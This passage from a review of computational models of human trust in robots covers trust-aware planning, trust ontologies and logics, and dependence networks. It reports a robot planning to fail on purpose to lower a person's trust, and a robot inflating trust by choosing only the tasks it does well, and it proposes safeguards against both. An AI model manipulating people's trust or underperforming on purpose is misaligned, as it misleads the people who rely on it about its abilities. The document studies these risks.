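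The researchers then compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first. They tested both online with 201 people and in a laboratory with 20. The robot never failed in either trial. The trust-aware robot took the bottles first and left the glass until last, and its teams earned significantly more points. Online, people working with the trust-aware robot took over the can 54% less often and the glass 31% less often. In the laboratory, the reductions were 100% and 71%.

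These results support starting with easy objects, but they do not show that the robot needed to estimate trust. A robot with a fixed bottles-first rule could have used much the same order, and Chen and colleagues did not test one. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers suggest this is because early successes with the can and glass raised trust more than later ones did, which made up for the extra takeovers.

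### A robot that fails on purpose

Chen and colleagues also worked out the best plan for a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would be worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should take over. The robot should therefore reach for the glass first, before the person has come to trust it.

They then allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3. The best plan was now to start with the can to test the person's trust. If the person took over, the robot inferred that her trust was already low and reached for the glass. If she let it continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose to lower her trust before reaching for the glass.

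Dropping three bottles loses the team at most 0.9 points, so this strange plan is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass (0.9/7.8 ≈ 0.12).

Chen and colleagues compared this plan with one that tried to maximise trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each, the first averaged −1.36 points and the second −1.65, so higher trust led to worse results. No real person saw the robot fail on purpose, so we do not know how people would react, especially if they realised the failures were deliberate.

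### Carrying trust from one task to another

Chen and colleagues use a single score for trust in the robot, which they list as a limitation. Describing the nurse's trust takes at least two scores, one for the corridor and one for the lift. But completely separate scores would leave out how success in one place affects what people expect in the other.

According to *TIP* (2023), Harold Soh and his co-authors model trust as a function that changes over time and predict how far a person will trust a robot in different tasks. Vinanzi and colleagues report that Soh's team applied the idea to robots that fetch objects and to autonomous vehicles. *TIP* itself models how trust passes between people.

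We can see the effect by extending the beta model, though this is much simpler than Soh's method. Suppose each corridor trip counts as some fraction of a lift ride, depending on how similar the nurse thinks the two tasks are. She sees 40 successful corridor trips and then ten lift rides, of which eight succeed:

| Weight of a corridor trip | Trust in the lift after 40 corridor trips | After ten lift rides as well |
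|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A little carry-over brings her estimate close to the true figure of 0.80 before she has seen any lift rides. Too much carry-over makes her trust the lift with routine samples, and the two failures she then sees do not change her mind. A robot with this model could detect this risk and show her its separate record in the lift.

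It is difficult to find out which tasks a person considers similar. One solution is to describe each task by the abilities it requires. A 2022 model by Ali and colleagues compares each task's requirements with the abilities of the person and the robot, and assigns the task to one of them. Corridor trips and lift rides both require navigation, but only lift rides require good timing at the doors. A nurse who thought in these terms would learn about the robot's navigation from its corridor trips, but not about its timing.

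### Newer signals

Some recent models estimate trust from measurements of the person's body rather than from the robot's record. One is the program that Campagna and colleagues tested in the salt-pouring experiment. It averages the person's movements over a whole robot motion, so in this form it can help the robot choose its next motion but cannot correct the current one.

Machine-learned models have slowly become more common since 2021. One used data from people in a Tesla on a real road, a rare test outside the laboratory. Vinanzi and colleagues also think large language models are promising because they could detect signs of trust in conversation. They advise using a language model as one part of a larger system, because they do not think its fluent answers can replace an explicit account of a person's beliefs and intentions.

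### Predicting ratings is not predicting reliance

Guo and Yang's model predicts people's trust ratings, but a robot usually needs predictions of their behavior. Across the studies Patton reviewed, the average correlation between trust and use was only 0.15, so a model could predict ratings almost perfectly and still predict reliance poorly.

The nurse's choice also depends on the stakes, so to predict it, a robot needs information about the load and her alternatives as well as her trust. Chen and colleagues' model comes closer to this because it includes the rewards and predicts whether people will take over.

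Researchers have not agreed on how to test these models. Vinanzi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the papers they reviewed used the trust value from their own model as a measure of success. This can show how a system behaves, but not whether that value matches anyone's trust. Only two papers compared their model with other researchers' methods.

A better test would be to predict each decision to rely on the robot or take over, for people and tasks not used to build the model. Researchers should also compare the predictions with those of simple rules, such as assuming that people will repeat their last decision. If adding a trust estimate does not improve the predictions, the robot doesn't need it.

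### Simulated people

Of the 101 models, 55 had been tested only in computer simulations, 30 only on physical robots, and eight only online, where people watched videos or used a simulated robot. The other eight had been tested in more than one of these ways. Simulations are cheap and safe, and they can expose errors in a program. But if a simulated person follows the same rules as the robot's model of her, the model will seem very accurate even if real people behave differently.

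Kalluri's simulation of human-robot teams shows that a plausible rule can produce unrealistic results. The simulation ranked the influences on trust in much the same order as published experiments (rank correlation 0.83), and each failure affected trust more than each success did. But over whole runs, losses of trust were only 0.07 to 0.55 times as large as gains, compared with a benchmark of about 1.5 from earlier research.

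Kalluri attributes this to trust repair, which kept working throughout the simulation. Experiments with people suggest that repair messages restore little trust, so the simulated repairs may have been unrealistically effective.

### When a robot learns to manipulate trust

A robot that can predict how its actions affect a person's trust can also exploit that trust. In a 2019 study cited by Vinanzi and colleagues, Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh examined whether a robot could use a person's trust to influence them in a shared task.

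Suppose a hospital rewards its delivery robot for high trust. The robot chooses 18 corridor trips and completes them all. In the beta model with equal weights, the nurse's trust rises to 19/20, or 0.95. If she assumes that the robot does equally well everywhere, she will now send a routine sample by lift when she would do better to carry it herself. Every success was real, but the robot misled her by choosing only corridor trips.

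Chen and colleagues' robot used the same tactic when it started with the bottles. The tactic helped in that case because the robot could carry the glass. We can distinguish this case from the other only by comparing people's trust with what the robot can do.

Robots can also raise trust through the way they move. Campagna and colleagues used a program to search for the motions that people said increased their trust the most. Some of these motions may make an accident less likely, but others may only make the robot look safer.

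### Ways to prevent manipulation

A designer can reward the robot for good results instead of high trust, and penalize it for the harm its failures cause the person. The delivery robot would then gain nothing by attracting samples that it was likely to lose. Kalluri's simulation also suggests that trust is a poor target, because the most productive scenario had the lowest trust, 38.2 out of 100. But this solution is incomplete, because Chen and colleagues' robot had this kind of reward and still planned to drop the bottles on purpose.

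Another possibility is to penalise the gap between a person's trust and the robot's reliability. Kalluri argues that researchers should track this gap separately from the level of trust. The penalty would remove the incentive to push trust too high, but the robot would need good estimates of both trust and reliability. The robot could also reduce the gap by failing deliberately.

Designers therefore need to limit a robot's methods as well as its goals. They can rule out deliberate failures and false statements, and have the robot give people the relevant facts. Chen and colleagues considered deliberate failure partly because their robot arm could not speak. A robot with a screen could warn people that it drops nine glasses out of ten. More generally, a robot can either plan around a person's mistaken beliefs about its abilities or correct them.

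Vinanzi and colleagues add safeguards for the people whose trust a robot estimates. These people should know that the robot is monitoring them, agree to it, and help decide what information the robot may collect. Designers should protect people's data and check the system for bias. People should also be able to see an explanation of the robot's estimate and challenge the estimate. For example, if the nurse took over because there was water on the floor, she could tell the robot that she had not lost trust in it.

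## Representing trust in ontologies and logics

Many computational models represent trust only as a number. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) describes an early example by Marsh, which runs from −1 for total distrust to just below 1, with 0 for someone who is indifferent or knows too little to judge. If a robot estimates a nurse's trust in it at 0.8, that number does not explain why she hesitates. She may doubt that the robot can steer into the lift, or she may think it steers well but expect the lift to be full. Other researchers record the beliefs and goals behind the number, so that a program can reason about each of them.

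### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most of this work builds on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent by three kinds of mental state. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are situations it would like to see, and intentions are goals it has committed to pursuing. In *ONTrust* (Amaral, Sales and colleagues, 2026), wanting Brazil to win the next World Cup is an example of a desire, and intending to pay a bill is an example of an intention.

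To act, an agent also needs a set of actions, a library of plans that combine them, and resources, according to *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022). Each action has preconditions and results. The delivery robot might intend to get a sample to the laboratory and have a plan that consists of a corridor trip, a lift ride and another corridor trip. A precondition of the lift ride is that the lift has room. If the robot believes that the lift is full, it has to wait or find another plan.

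In a robot, these beliefs and intentions are entries in a program, and the words do not imply that the robot has feelings or experiences. The vocabulary is useful because it also fits people, so a robot can compare the nurse's beliefs with its own.

### Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) describe trust as a mental state that one agent has towards another, about an action and the goal it serves. Only an agent with goals can trust, because an agent that wants nothing has no reason to care what others do. The theory lists the beliefs that make up trust. For the nurse, the main ones are:

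- Competence: the robot is able to take the sample to the laboratory.
- Disposition: it will actually do so.
- Dependence: she needs the robot for this, or is at least better off using it.
- Fulfilment: the sample will get there.

When the trustee is an agent with goals, the trustor also believes that the trustee has decided to act (willingness), will not change its mind (persistence) and knows that it can do the job (self-confidence). For a robot assigned a delivery, the rough equivalents are that its scheduler has accepted the delivery, no other job will displace the delivery, and the robot's records list delivery among the tasks it can do.

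Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish *internal* trust, which is trust in the robot's own competence and disposition, from *external* trust, which concerns the conditions, such as whether the lift works and has room. The less the nurse worries about the conditions, the less internal trust she needs before she hands over the sample.

Trust can lead to delegation, in which the nurse gives the robot part of her own plan. Like trust and reliance, trust and delegation can each occur without the other. In an example from Amaral and colleagues, a driver whose car has broken down in a remote place pays a stranger 100 dollars in advance to fetch his tools and fix it. She delegates the repair because she has no other choice, even if she does not trust him.

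The decision to delegate also depends on how much risk a person accepts. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for a limit on acceptable damage, above which a person won't delegate, whatever the odds. The expected-value rule for the delivery robot has no such limit, so a nurse following it should hand over even irreplaceable tissue if the robot is reliable enough. A nurse with a damage limit might refuse however reliable the robot is.

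This also separates two mistakes that both look like overtrust. A person may overestimate a robot, or she may judge it correctly and accept too much risk. Better information about the robot would correct only the first mistake. The students who suspected that a robot might be carrying a bomb, but let it into their building anyway, may have made the second.

### Two nurses with the same trust score

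Castelfranchi and Falcone also give a formula for the degree of trust. It multiplies the strengths of three beliefs: that the conditions are right, that the trustee is able, and that it will act. Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ben, are each thinking of sending a routine sample by lift:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is able to make the trip | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| The lift will have room and its doors will stay open | 0.82 | 0.98 |
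| The robot will carry out the job | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of trust | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Degree of trust if the hospital keeps the lift clear | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Degree of trust if engineers perfect the robot | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Both nurses are below the threshold of 0.9 for a routine sample, so both carry it by hand. Ana doubts the conditions and Ben doubts the robot, a difference that a single score would not capture. If the hospital reserves the lift for staff, Ana will start using the robot but Ben will not.

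The robot's trouble in the lift comes from doors and crowds, so Ana is right. If her figures are accurate, Ben will lose 4 units of value on every trip he makes by hand once the lift is clear, as much as a nurse loses by undertrusting the robot in the corridor. Ben needs evidence of the robot's ability, such as its record in an empty lift. Ana would learn little from the same evidence because she already thinks the robot is able.

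The formula is less convincing than the distinction. It assumes the beliefs are independent, yet Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that an able trustee copes better with bad conditions. If the robot could get through half of the bad rides by waiting for the next lift, its chance of success on Ana's figures would be about 0.89, not 0.80. Multiplication also lowers the result whenever the model splits a belief into parts. The full formula splits the belief that the trustee will act into intention and persistence, and four beliefs held at 0.95 give a degree of trust of only 0.81.

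### Is this more than probability?

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than a probability. If it were only that, they say, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right that the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than for the probability that the boy will attack her, because the father needs grounds for an estimate. A probability alone also cannot explain why the boy's morals matter to that estimate but the colour of his car does not.

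This is a good argument against representing trust as a single number, but not against using probabilities. A Bayesian network, like the one in OPTIMo, could hold separate probabilities for the robot's ability and the state of the lift, and distinguish Ana from Ben equally well. The theory contributes an account of which beliefs a model should include.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also make the stronger claim that people may decide differently even when the overall probability of success is the same. Someone might give a hard task to a trustee she thinks highly of, but refuse to give an easy one to a trustee she doubts. This is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than an experiment. Under the expected-value rule, Ana and Ben should make the same choice if nothing about the lift or the robot can change.

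### ONTrust, a reference ontology

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that states what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate. Different programs can then exchange information about trust without confusing, say, a person's belief with the robot's actual ability. Amaral and colleagues built ONTrust largely on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. These are some of its main classes:

| Class | Meaning | On the ward |
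|---|---|---|
| Trustor | An agent with goals and beliefs | The nurse |
| Trustee | A person, object or institution whose behaviour affects the trustor's goal | The robot |
| Intention | What the trustor wants to achieve | To get the sample to the laboratory |
| Capability belief | The trustee can do what the trustor wants | "It can ride the lift" |
| Vulnerability belief | The trustee's weaknesses will not stop it | "A closing door won't stop it" |
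| Intention belief | The trustee means to do it (only if it is an agent) | "It has accepted the job" |
| Influence | Something that strengthens or weakens a belief | The crowd she sees by the lift |
| Trusted delegation | The trustor hands over the goal and believes the trustee is committed to it | She gives the robot the sample |

Relations connect these classes. Trust *inheres in* the trustor, so it cannot exist without her. It *is about* an intention and has beliefs as parts. Each belief has an intensity, and a capability belief also has a performance level. For example, the nurse can be certain (high intensity) that the robot rides the lift badly (low performance level).

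ONTrust also limits what a program may infer. For example, trust does not automatically pass along a chain. If the nurse trusts a porter to choose how samples travel, and the porter trusts the robot to carry them, the program cannot conclude from this alone that the nurse trusts the robot.

The ontology distinguishes several types of trust by the trustee's commitment. In *weak trust*, the trustor believes that the trustee has committed to her goal. In *strong trust*, she knows of an explicit commitment under an agreement. An object cannot make commitments, so the ontology assigns them to the people or organisation responsible for it. Amaral and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, which fits Ryan's point about responsibility.

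### Asking the ontology a question

A model of trust should let an organisation find out which of a trustee's capabilities and vulnerabilities the trustor's beliefs are about. Amaral, Sales and colleagues set this requirement in *Modeling Trust in Enterprise Architecture*, which uses an earlier version of the ontology. For the ward, the question might be: "What does the nurse believe the robot can do, how well, and what influenced each belief?" In a simplified form of SPARQL, a standard query language, with invented names for the relations, it looks like this:

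```
SELECT ?belief ?level ?source
WHERE {
  :nurseTrust  :hasCapabilityBelief  ?belief .
  ?belief      :performanceLevel     ?level .
  ?influence   :affects              ?belief ;
               :comesFrom            ?source .
}
```

The answer could be:

| Belief | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|
| It can carry a sample along the corridor | High | Forty trips she has watched |
| It can ride the lift | Low | The crowd at visiting time |

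A program could infer from the last column that the nurse's doubts about the lift come from the crowd rather than from a fault in the robot. A robot could also use such inferences to explain itself.

The query needs that column because ONTrust does not store conditions as a separate belief. In its example, Nat trusts Carl to drive her to the airport on a sunny day but not in snow. The ontology represents her perception of the snow as an influence that lowers her belief in Carl's driving, which is reasonable because driving in snow takes more skill. But if the designer leaves out the influence, Nat seems to think Carl is a bad driver, and Ana's doubts about the lift look the same as Ben's doubts about the robot.

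In *The Many Facets of Trust*, Baratella, Amaral and colleagues make the situation part of the trust relation, so that a trustor trusts a trustee for a goal in a situation. For example, Tom trusts Roger Federer to play well on the grass at Wimbledon, but not on the clay at Roland Garros. On the ward, trusting the robot in a clear lift and trusting it in a crowded lift would be two separate cases. This makes the conditions harder to forget, but someone has to decide which situations to list.

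### What a consistent ontology can get wrong

Amaral and colleagues checked ONTrust with a program that generates examples that obey the ontology's rules. Some examples made no sense because they counted one agent's intention and another agent's beliefs together as trust. On the ward, this would mean combining a doctor's wish for a test result with the nurse's opinion of the robot. The researchers added rules to exclude such cases.

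The ontology ONTrust has also been used to describe two published studies, one of electronic voting in Brazil and one of medical diagnosis. In an experiment from the diagnosis study, people trusted diagnoses from human doctors more than diagnoses from AI. ONTrust classifies trust in the human doctor as strong, because an employment contract formalises the doctor's commitment, and trust in the AI doctor as weak, because there is no clear agreement.

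This description is useful but does not show that the contract caused the difference. Amaral and colleagues entered "high" trust for the human and "medium" for the AI because the experiment had already found that people trusted the human more. An ontology can also be consistent and still contain a false or uncertain claim. For example, they list the severity of the disease as an influence, although its effect was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for people's familiarity with technology.

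### A minimal logic of trust

An ontology mainly describes what exists, while a logic also has rules for working out what follows. Herzig, in *A minimal logic of trust*, expresses a version of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory with as few ingredients as possible. In slightly adapted notation, they are:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(*j*, *p*) | Agent *j* controls *p*, so *j* can change whether *p* is true |
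| T(*j*, *p*) | Agent *j* attempts to change *p* |
| X *φ* | *φ* will be true at the next step |
| □ *φ* | *φ* is true whatever the agents attempt |
| B(*i*, *φ*) | Agent *i* believes *φ* |

A fact changes at the next step exactly when some agent both controls it and attempts to change it. Suppose one person tries to turn on the heating and close the window, but controls only the heating. At the next step the heating is on, the window is still open, and she is still trying to close it.

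Let *p* be "the sample is in the laboratory", which is false at the moment. The nurse trusts the robot to deliver the sample if four things hold:

1. *Goal:* X *p* is true in every future she prefers.
2. *Can:* she believes C(robot, *p*).
3. *Will:* she believes T(robot, *p*).
4. *Causes:* she believes □((C(robot, *p*) ∧ T(robot, *p*)) → X *p*). In words, if the robot can and does attempt the delivery, the sample will arrive whatever anyone else attempts.

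Together, the last three beliefs imply that she also holds Castelfranchi and Falcone's fulfilment belief, that the sample will arrive, so a program does not have to store it separately. The sample may still not arrive, because the logic allows beliefs to be false.

The definitions also imply, less realistically, that everyone who trusts believes that she trusts, because in this logic anyone who believes something also believes that she believes it. But people often trust without noticing it, as in Nguyen's example of someone walking on firm ground.

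A formal definition can also cover more than its author's explanation of it. Herzig describes *distrust* as a belief that the trustee will act badly for the trustor, and *mistrust* as a lack of information about the trustee. The formula for distrust requires the trustor to believe that the trustee is able but unwilling, so it does not fit a nurse who thinks the robot is incapable. The formula for mistrust requires only that the trustor lack the beliefs that make up trust, so the nurse counts as mistrustful even if she has watched the robot fail many times.

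### What the computer can check, and at what cost

A program can use a logic in two main ways. It can test whether a set of statements is *satisfiable*, meaning they could all be true together. It can also do *model checking*, which tests whether a statement is true in a given description of a system. A hospital could use model checking to look for situations where a nurse trusts the robot with a task it cannot do.

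Without beliefs, both tasks are PSpace-complete in Herzig's logic. The memory needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but every known general method can take exponentially long. Testing satisfiability is harder in a standard logic of agency, where it is NExpTime-complete, so no general method can always be fast. Herzig conjectures, but does not prove, that adding beliefs to the minimal logic leaves the complexity of testing satisfiability unchanged.

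This logic is too simple to represent the difference between Ana and Ben. Any attempt succeeds if the agent has control, so both a crowded lift and a robot with poor steering appear as a lack of control. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, uses a richer logic that treats opportunity, skill, ability and willingness separately. *A logic of trust and reputation* uses another, which covers time and choice and distinguishes trust on a particular occasion from a standing disposition to trust.

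Herzig's logic has no operators for probability. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) present a logic that does, PRTL*, in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*. It also has operators for belief, goal, intention and capability, and for three kinds of trust. These are trust in a trustee's competence, trust in its disposition, and trust that relying on it is necessary or better than not relying on it. PRTL* can express statements such as "the nurse will eventually trust the robot, with probability at least 0.9, to complete the delivery".

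Huang and colleagues illustrate the approach with a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40 and can share it equally or keep it all. Alice therefore gains on average only if the probability that Bob shares is above one half. In the logic, Alice can base her estimate of this probability on what she thinks Bob's goals are as well as on what she has seen him do.

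This makes the logic far more expressive, but also much harder to use. An agent's beliefs may depend on everything that has happened so far, and that history can grow without limit. As a result, model checking for the full logic is undecidable, which means that no program can give the correct answer in every case. Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions that a computer can check, some of them efficiently, but designers who want guarantees must give up some of the full logic's expressiveness.

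### Where the beliefs come from

Someone has to supply the beliefs that ontologies and logics of trust represent. Castelfranchi and Falcone name many possible sources, including observation, reasoning, reputation and stereotypes. But a robot that sees a nurse carry a sample by hand cannot tell from that alone whether she doubts its steering or expects a crowded lift. The robot could ask her, or see whether she uses it when the lift is empty. A detailed model has more unknowns than a single score, so the robot needs more evidence to fill it in.

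Errors can also matter more in a detailed model. If the robot wrongly concludes that Ben is worried about crowds, it may keep telling him that the lift is empty when he is actually worried about the robot's steering. A single score would at least avoid this error, because it doesn't include reasons.

### Trust that does not depend on reasons

Both feelings and beliefs affect trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone write in their 2020 chapter *Trust: Perspectives in Cognitive Science* that trust combines rationality and feeling. ONTrust includes emotions as influences on trust, and cites research in which happiness and gratitude raised it while anger lowered it. But in the ontology, an emotion can affect trust only by changing one of the beliefs that make up trust. A nurse who feels uneasy near a large robot, however, may believe that it is capable, safe and on its way to the laboratory, and still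 not want to use it. Herzig's logic has no operator for feelings.

### Tests on people

None of these works reports an experiment that tests whether its structure predicts people's reliance better than a single score does. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue from examples. Herzig's results are mathematical, and Huang and colleagues list definitions and results about computation as their contributions. ONTrust comes closest to human data, but it describes published findings and makes no new predictions.

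The case of Ana and Ben suggests an experiment. Researchers could ask people to rate their overall trust in a robot, its ability, and the conditions, each separately, and then improve either the robot or the conditions. If the ratings of ability and conditions predicted who would start using the robot and the overall rating did not, the extra detail would be worth the effort.

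## Trust in networks of agents that need one another

Ana and Ben could each choose whether to use the robot, because either nurse could carry the sample by hand. A nurse who cannot leave her patients and has no porters on her ward must use the robot or leave the sample where it is. How selective she can be depends on who else could help her and what those helpers need from her.

In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, Falcone and Castelfranchi study agents that need one another. A dependence network maps which agents, whether people or machines, need which others, and for what.

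### Power and the lack of it

The theory starts from an agent's power over a task. An agent has power if its skills and resources give it a probability of success above a high threshold in the circumstances. It lacks power if the probability is below a lower threshold, and its power is uncertain if the probability is between the two. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the delivery robot has power over corridor trips (0.98), but its power over lift rides (0.80) is uncertain.

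An agent also has to know it has a power before it can use it. A robot that can open fire doors but has no record of this skill will wait at a door for help. Correcting its records could therefore be enough to increase its power.

One agent depends on another for a task when it cannot do the task itself and the other agent can. The theory also counts cases in which an agent could do the task itself but would find that less convenient. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about trust, because an agent that can do the task itself can turn down a bad partner and still reach its goal.

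### Kinds of dependence

| Kind | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | One agent needs another, whether or not anyone knows it | The robot cannot open a fire door, but a porter can |
| Believed (or subjective) | Someone thinks that one agent needs another, rightly or wrongly | The porter thinks the robot can open the door itself |
| Reciprocal | Two agents need each other for different goals | A nurse needs the robot to take a sample, and the robot needs her to empty its tray |
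| Mutual | Two agents need each other for the same goal | Two porters have to lift a patient together |
| OR | Any one of several agents would do | Either of two robots could take the sample |
| AND | Several agents all have to help | A porter has to load the sample and a robot has to carry it |

Reciprocal dependence leads to exchange, in which one side can take the help it wants and give nothing back. Mutual dependence leads to cooperation. If two porters are carrying a patient and one lets go, he also fails at his own task. Doubts about a partner's willingness therefore matter more in exchange than in cooperation, while doubts about competence matter in both.

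Partners have to be more reliable in an AND-dependence than in an OR-dependence. Suppose two robots each succeed 80% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. If either will do and there is time to try both, the chance of success is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. If both have to succeed, it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Each partner in an AND-dependence can also hold out for better terms, since the others cannot replace it.

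### How a wrong belief changes bargaining power

Suppose the ward's robot has broken down and Ana cannot leave the ward. Carl, a porter, could take her sample, and he needs her to unlock a cupboard. The pharmacy's robot could also take it, and needs someone on the ward to empty its tray. Ben wants Carl's help too, and can offer him something in return.

The theory measures Ana's bargaining power by counting the agents that can help her and also need her. Each one counts for less if other agents are competing for its help. If we ignore differences in ability, a partner with *r* such rivals adds 1/(1 + *r*). Carl has one rival for his help and the pharmacy robot has none, so Ana's bargaining power is

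1/(1 + 1) + 1/(1 + 0) = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

This is her power if everyone knows the facts. In practice, Ana and a partner can only strike a deal if both of them recognise that they need each other:

| What the agents believe | Partners Ana can bargain with | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the facts | Carl and the pharmacy robot | 1.5 |
| Ana thinks the pharmacy robot carries only medicines | Carl | 0.5 |
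| The pharmacy robot has no record that Ana can empty its tray | Carl | 0.5 |
| Ana knows the facts, but thinks a second porter is on duty as well | Carl and the pharmacy robot | 1.5, but she may waste a request |

In the second and third cases, Ana loses two thirds of her bargaining power although nobody's skills or resources have changed. Carl now seems to be the only one who can help her, so he can ask for more than an unlocked cupboard.

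Carl also has a reason not to correct her. The theory lists several ways an agent can make others more dependent on it. It can take away a resource they have, convince them that they lack it, give them a new need, make its competitors look less capable or less willing, or make itself look better. If Carl tells Ana that the pharmacy robot often loses samples, he lowers her trust in the robot and raises his own bargaining power, whether or not the story is true.

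Falcone and Castelfranchi call the trust that others place in an agent its *trust capital*. An agent can have this capital without knowing it, or think it has more than it does. A robot maker that learns hospitals overrate its product can improve the robot, or it can profit from the mistake while hospitals have no good way to check. A certificate can help hospitals decide, but only if they have reason to trust its issuer.

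Trust and dependence overlap. If Ana believes she depends on Carl, she already believes he can take the sample, which is one part of trust. She still has to judge whether he will. His need for the cupboard gives him a motive to do so, so his dependence on her can be a reason for her to trust him.

### Early programs

DEPNET, an early program that Rosaria Conte and Jaime Sichman described in 1995, worked out which agents in an artificial population depended on which others. Sichman's *DEPINT* (1998) presented a successor in which each agent builds its own map of those dependencies and uses it to choose goals and partners.

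In the main example, the agents stand for researchers in a laboratory. One wants to write an article but cannot use the typesetting program LaTeX. Two colleagues can, but they refuse to help because they need nothing from him. He settles for a less important task that he can do alone. Then a newcomer arrives who knows LaTeX. The newcomer wants the same article written but has no plan for writing it, and so agrees to help.

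DEPINT also shows how an agent can discover a false belief. The first researcher wrongly infers that another newcomer can write a section on social simulation, and chooses his most important goal on that basis. When he asks for help, the newcomer replies that he lacks the skill, and the first researcher corrects his map. This works because agents in DEPINT never lie and always know their own abilities. A newcomer who overrated himself would have accepted, and the first researcher would have found the mistake only when the section went wrong.

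Knowing a dependence network accurately does not always give an agent an advantage. Marzo, Za and Spagnoletti (2013), in *Modeling Dependence Networks for Agent Based Simulation of Online and Offline Communities*, traced one run with four agents. Each had to use up seven resources in a fixed order and ask the others for any it was missing. One agent knew the network perfectly, while the others started with 6, 8 and 12 errors in their maps of it.

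The well-informed agent finished at the same time as the agents with 8 and 12 errors, and only one round before the agent with 6. As the agents overheard one another's requests and answers, their errors fell to 1, 1 and 5. We can't conclude from a single run that accurate knowledge is useless. The agents also gave away spare resources to anyone who asked, so knowing who needed whom gave an agent no bargaining advantage.

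*Agent Based Simulation of Trust Dynamics in Dependence Networks* (Za, Marzo and colleagues, 2015) adds trust to this design but reports no results. An agent's trust in another would start at 0 and then depend on how quickly the other responded to requests. A response after one round would set trust at 1, and a response after four rounds would set it at 1/4. Because agents would also respond sooner to those they depended on, this score would partly measure dependence.

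### A blocks world with a request board

In *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* (2023), Falcone and Sapienza compared the effects of trust and dependence by simulating six agents that shared a table and 32 blocks. The blocks came in four shapes, four colours and two weights. All six agents were programs, but three represented humans and three represented robots. The "humans" could move cylinders and cones, and the "robots" could move cubes and spheres, so no agent could move every block.

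Each agent started with five blocks. All six had the same goal of stacking two blue blocks and putting two light blocks on the table. An agent earned one point for each of these four blocks it placed, one for the stack and one for finishing everything, for a maximum of 6.

Every agent had a competence between 0 and 1, which was its chance of completing a task. The other agents could not see this number, so they used the beta distribution to estimate it from successes and failures. Each agent also had a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and dealt only with partners whose estimated competence was above it.

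In each round, an agent could take one action, such as getting a plan, getting a block or moving one. If it needed help, it went through these steps:

1. It read a shared board on which agents posted their requests.
2. It looked for a partner above its threshold that could do the task and had a request it could meet in return.
3. If both agreed, each did what the other had asked.
4. If it found no partner, it posted its own request and waited.

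Falcone and Sapienza call this mutual dependence. The agents had separate goals, however, so in the terms of the 2022 theory it is reciprocal.

### Results of the three experiments

The figures are averages over 1,000 runs of each experiment:

| Experiment | Threshold | Average score (out of 6) | Tasks delegated | Delegated tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No limit on exchanges; agents ask the most trusted partner first | 0.25 | 1.39 | 32% | 53% |
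| | 0.5 | 1.35 | 18% | 68% |
| | 0.75 | 1.27 | 6% | 76% |
| 2. One use of dependence; random choice among partners above the threshold | 0.25 | 1.21 | 13% | 52% |
| | 0.5 | 1.22 | 9% | 65% |
| | 0.75 | 1.25 | 4% | 68% |
| 3. As in 2, but with competence fixed at 0.4 or 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 22% | 63% |
| | 0.75 | 1.57 | 7% | 78% |

In the first experiment, the least selective agents scored 9.3% more than the most selective, even though a larger share of their delegated tasks failed. They made up for this by delegating 32 of every 100 tasks, about 17 of which succeeded. The most selective agents delegated six, of which between four and five succeeded.

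The order reversed in the second experiment, where the most selective agents led by 3.15%. Falcone and Sapienza attribute this to the limit on dependence, but they also changed how agents chose a partner. In the first experiment, an agent with a low threshold still asked the most trusted partner first and turned to weaker ones only after a refusal. In the second, it chose at random, so it might pick a weak partner while a strong one was free. That change alone could have made agents with a low threshold do worse.

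In the third experiment, the researchers gave three agents a competence of 0.4 and three a competence of 0.9 to make trust more useful. The most selective agents led by only about 1%.

These last two leads, 0.04 in the second experiment and 0.02 in the third, may be due to chance. Falcone and Sapienza do not report margins of error, but we can estimate them roughly. With six agents and three thresholds, 1,000 runs give about 2,000 scores for each threshold. If individual scores typically differ from the average by one point, chance could easily produce gaps of up to about 0.06. The gap of 0.12 in the first experiment is less likely to be due to chance.

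### What if failure is costly?

An agent that failed a task in this world lost only time and could try again. The delivery robot's rule shows why such conditions favour agents that will work with almost anyone. Its threshold, (*h* + *c*)/(*b* + *c*), falls to 0 when the agent loses nothing by failing (*c* = 0) and has no alternative (*h* = 0), so any partner with some chance of success is worth asking.

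In the first experiment, the least selective agents had about 12.4 more successful delegations per 100 tasks than the most selective agents, and 13.6 more failed ones. If we count only these, the least selective agents do better as long as the harm from a failure is less than about 0.9 times the benefit of a success.

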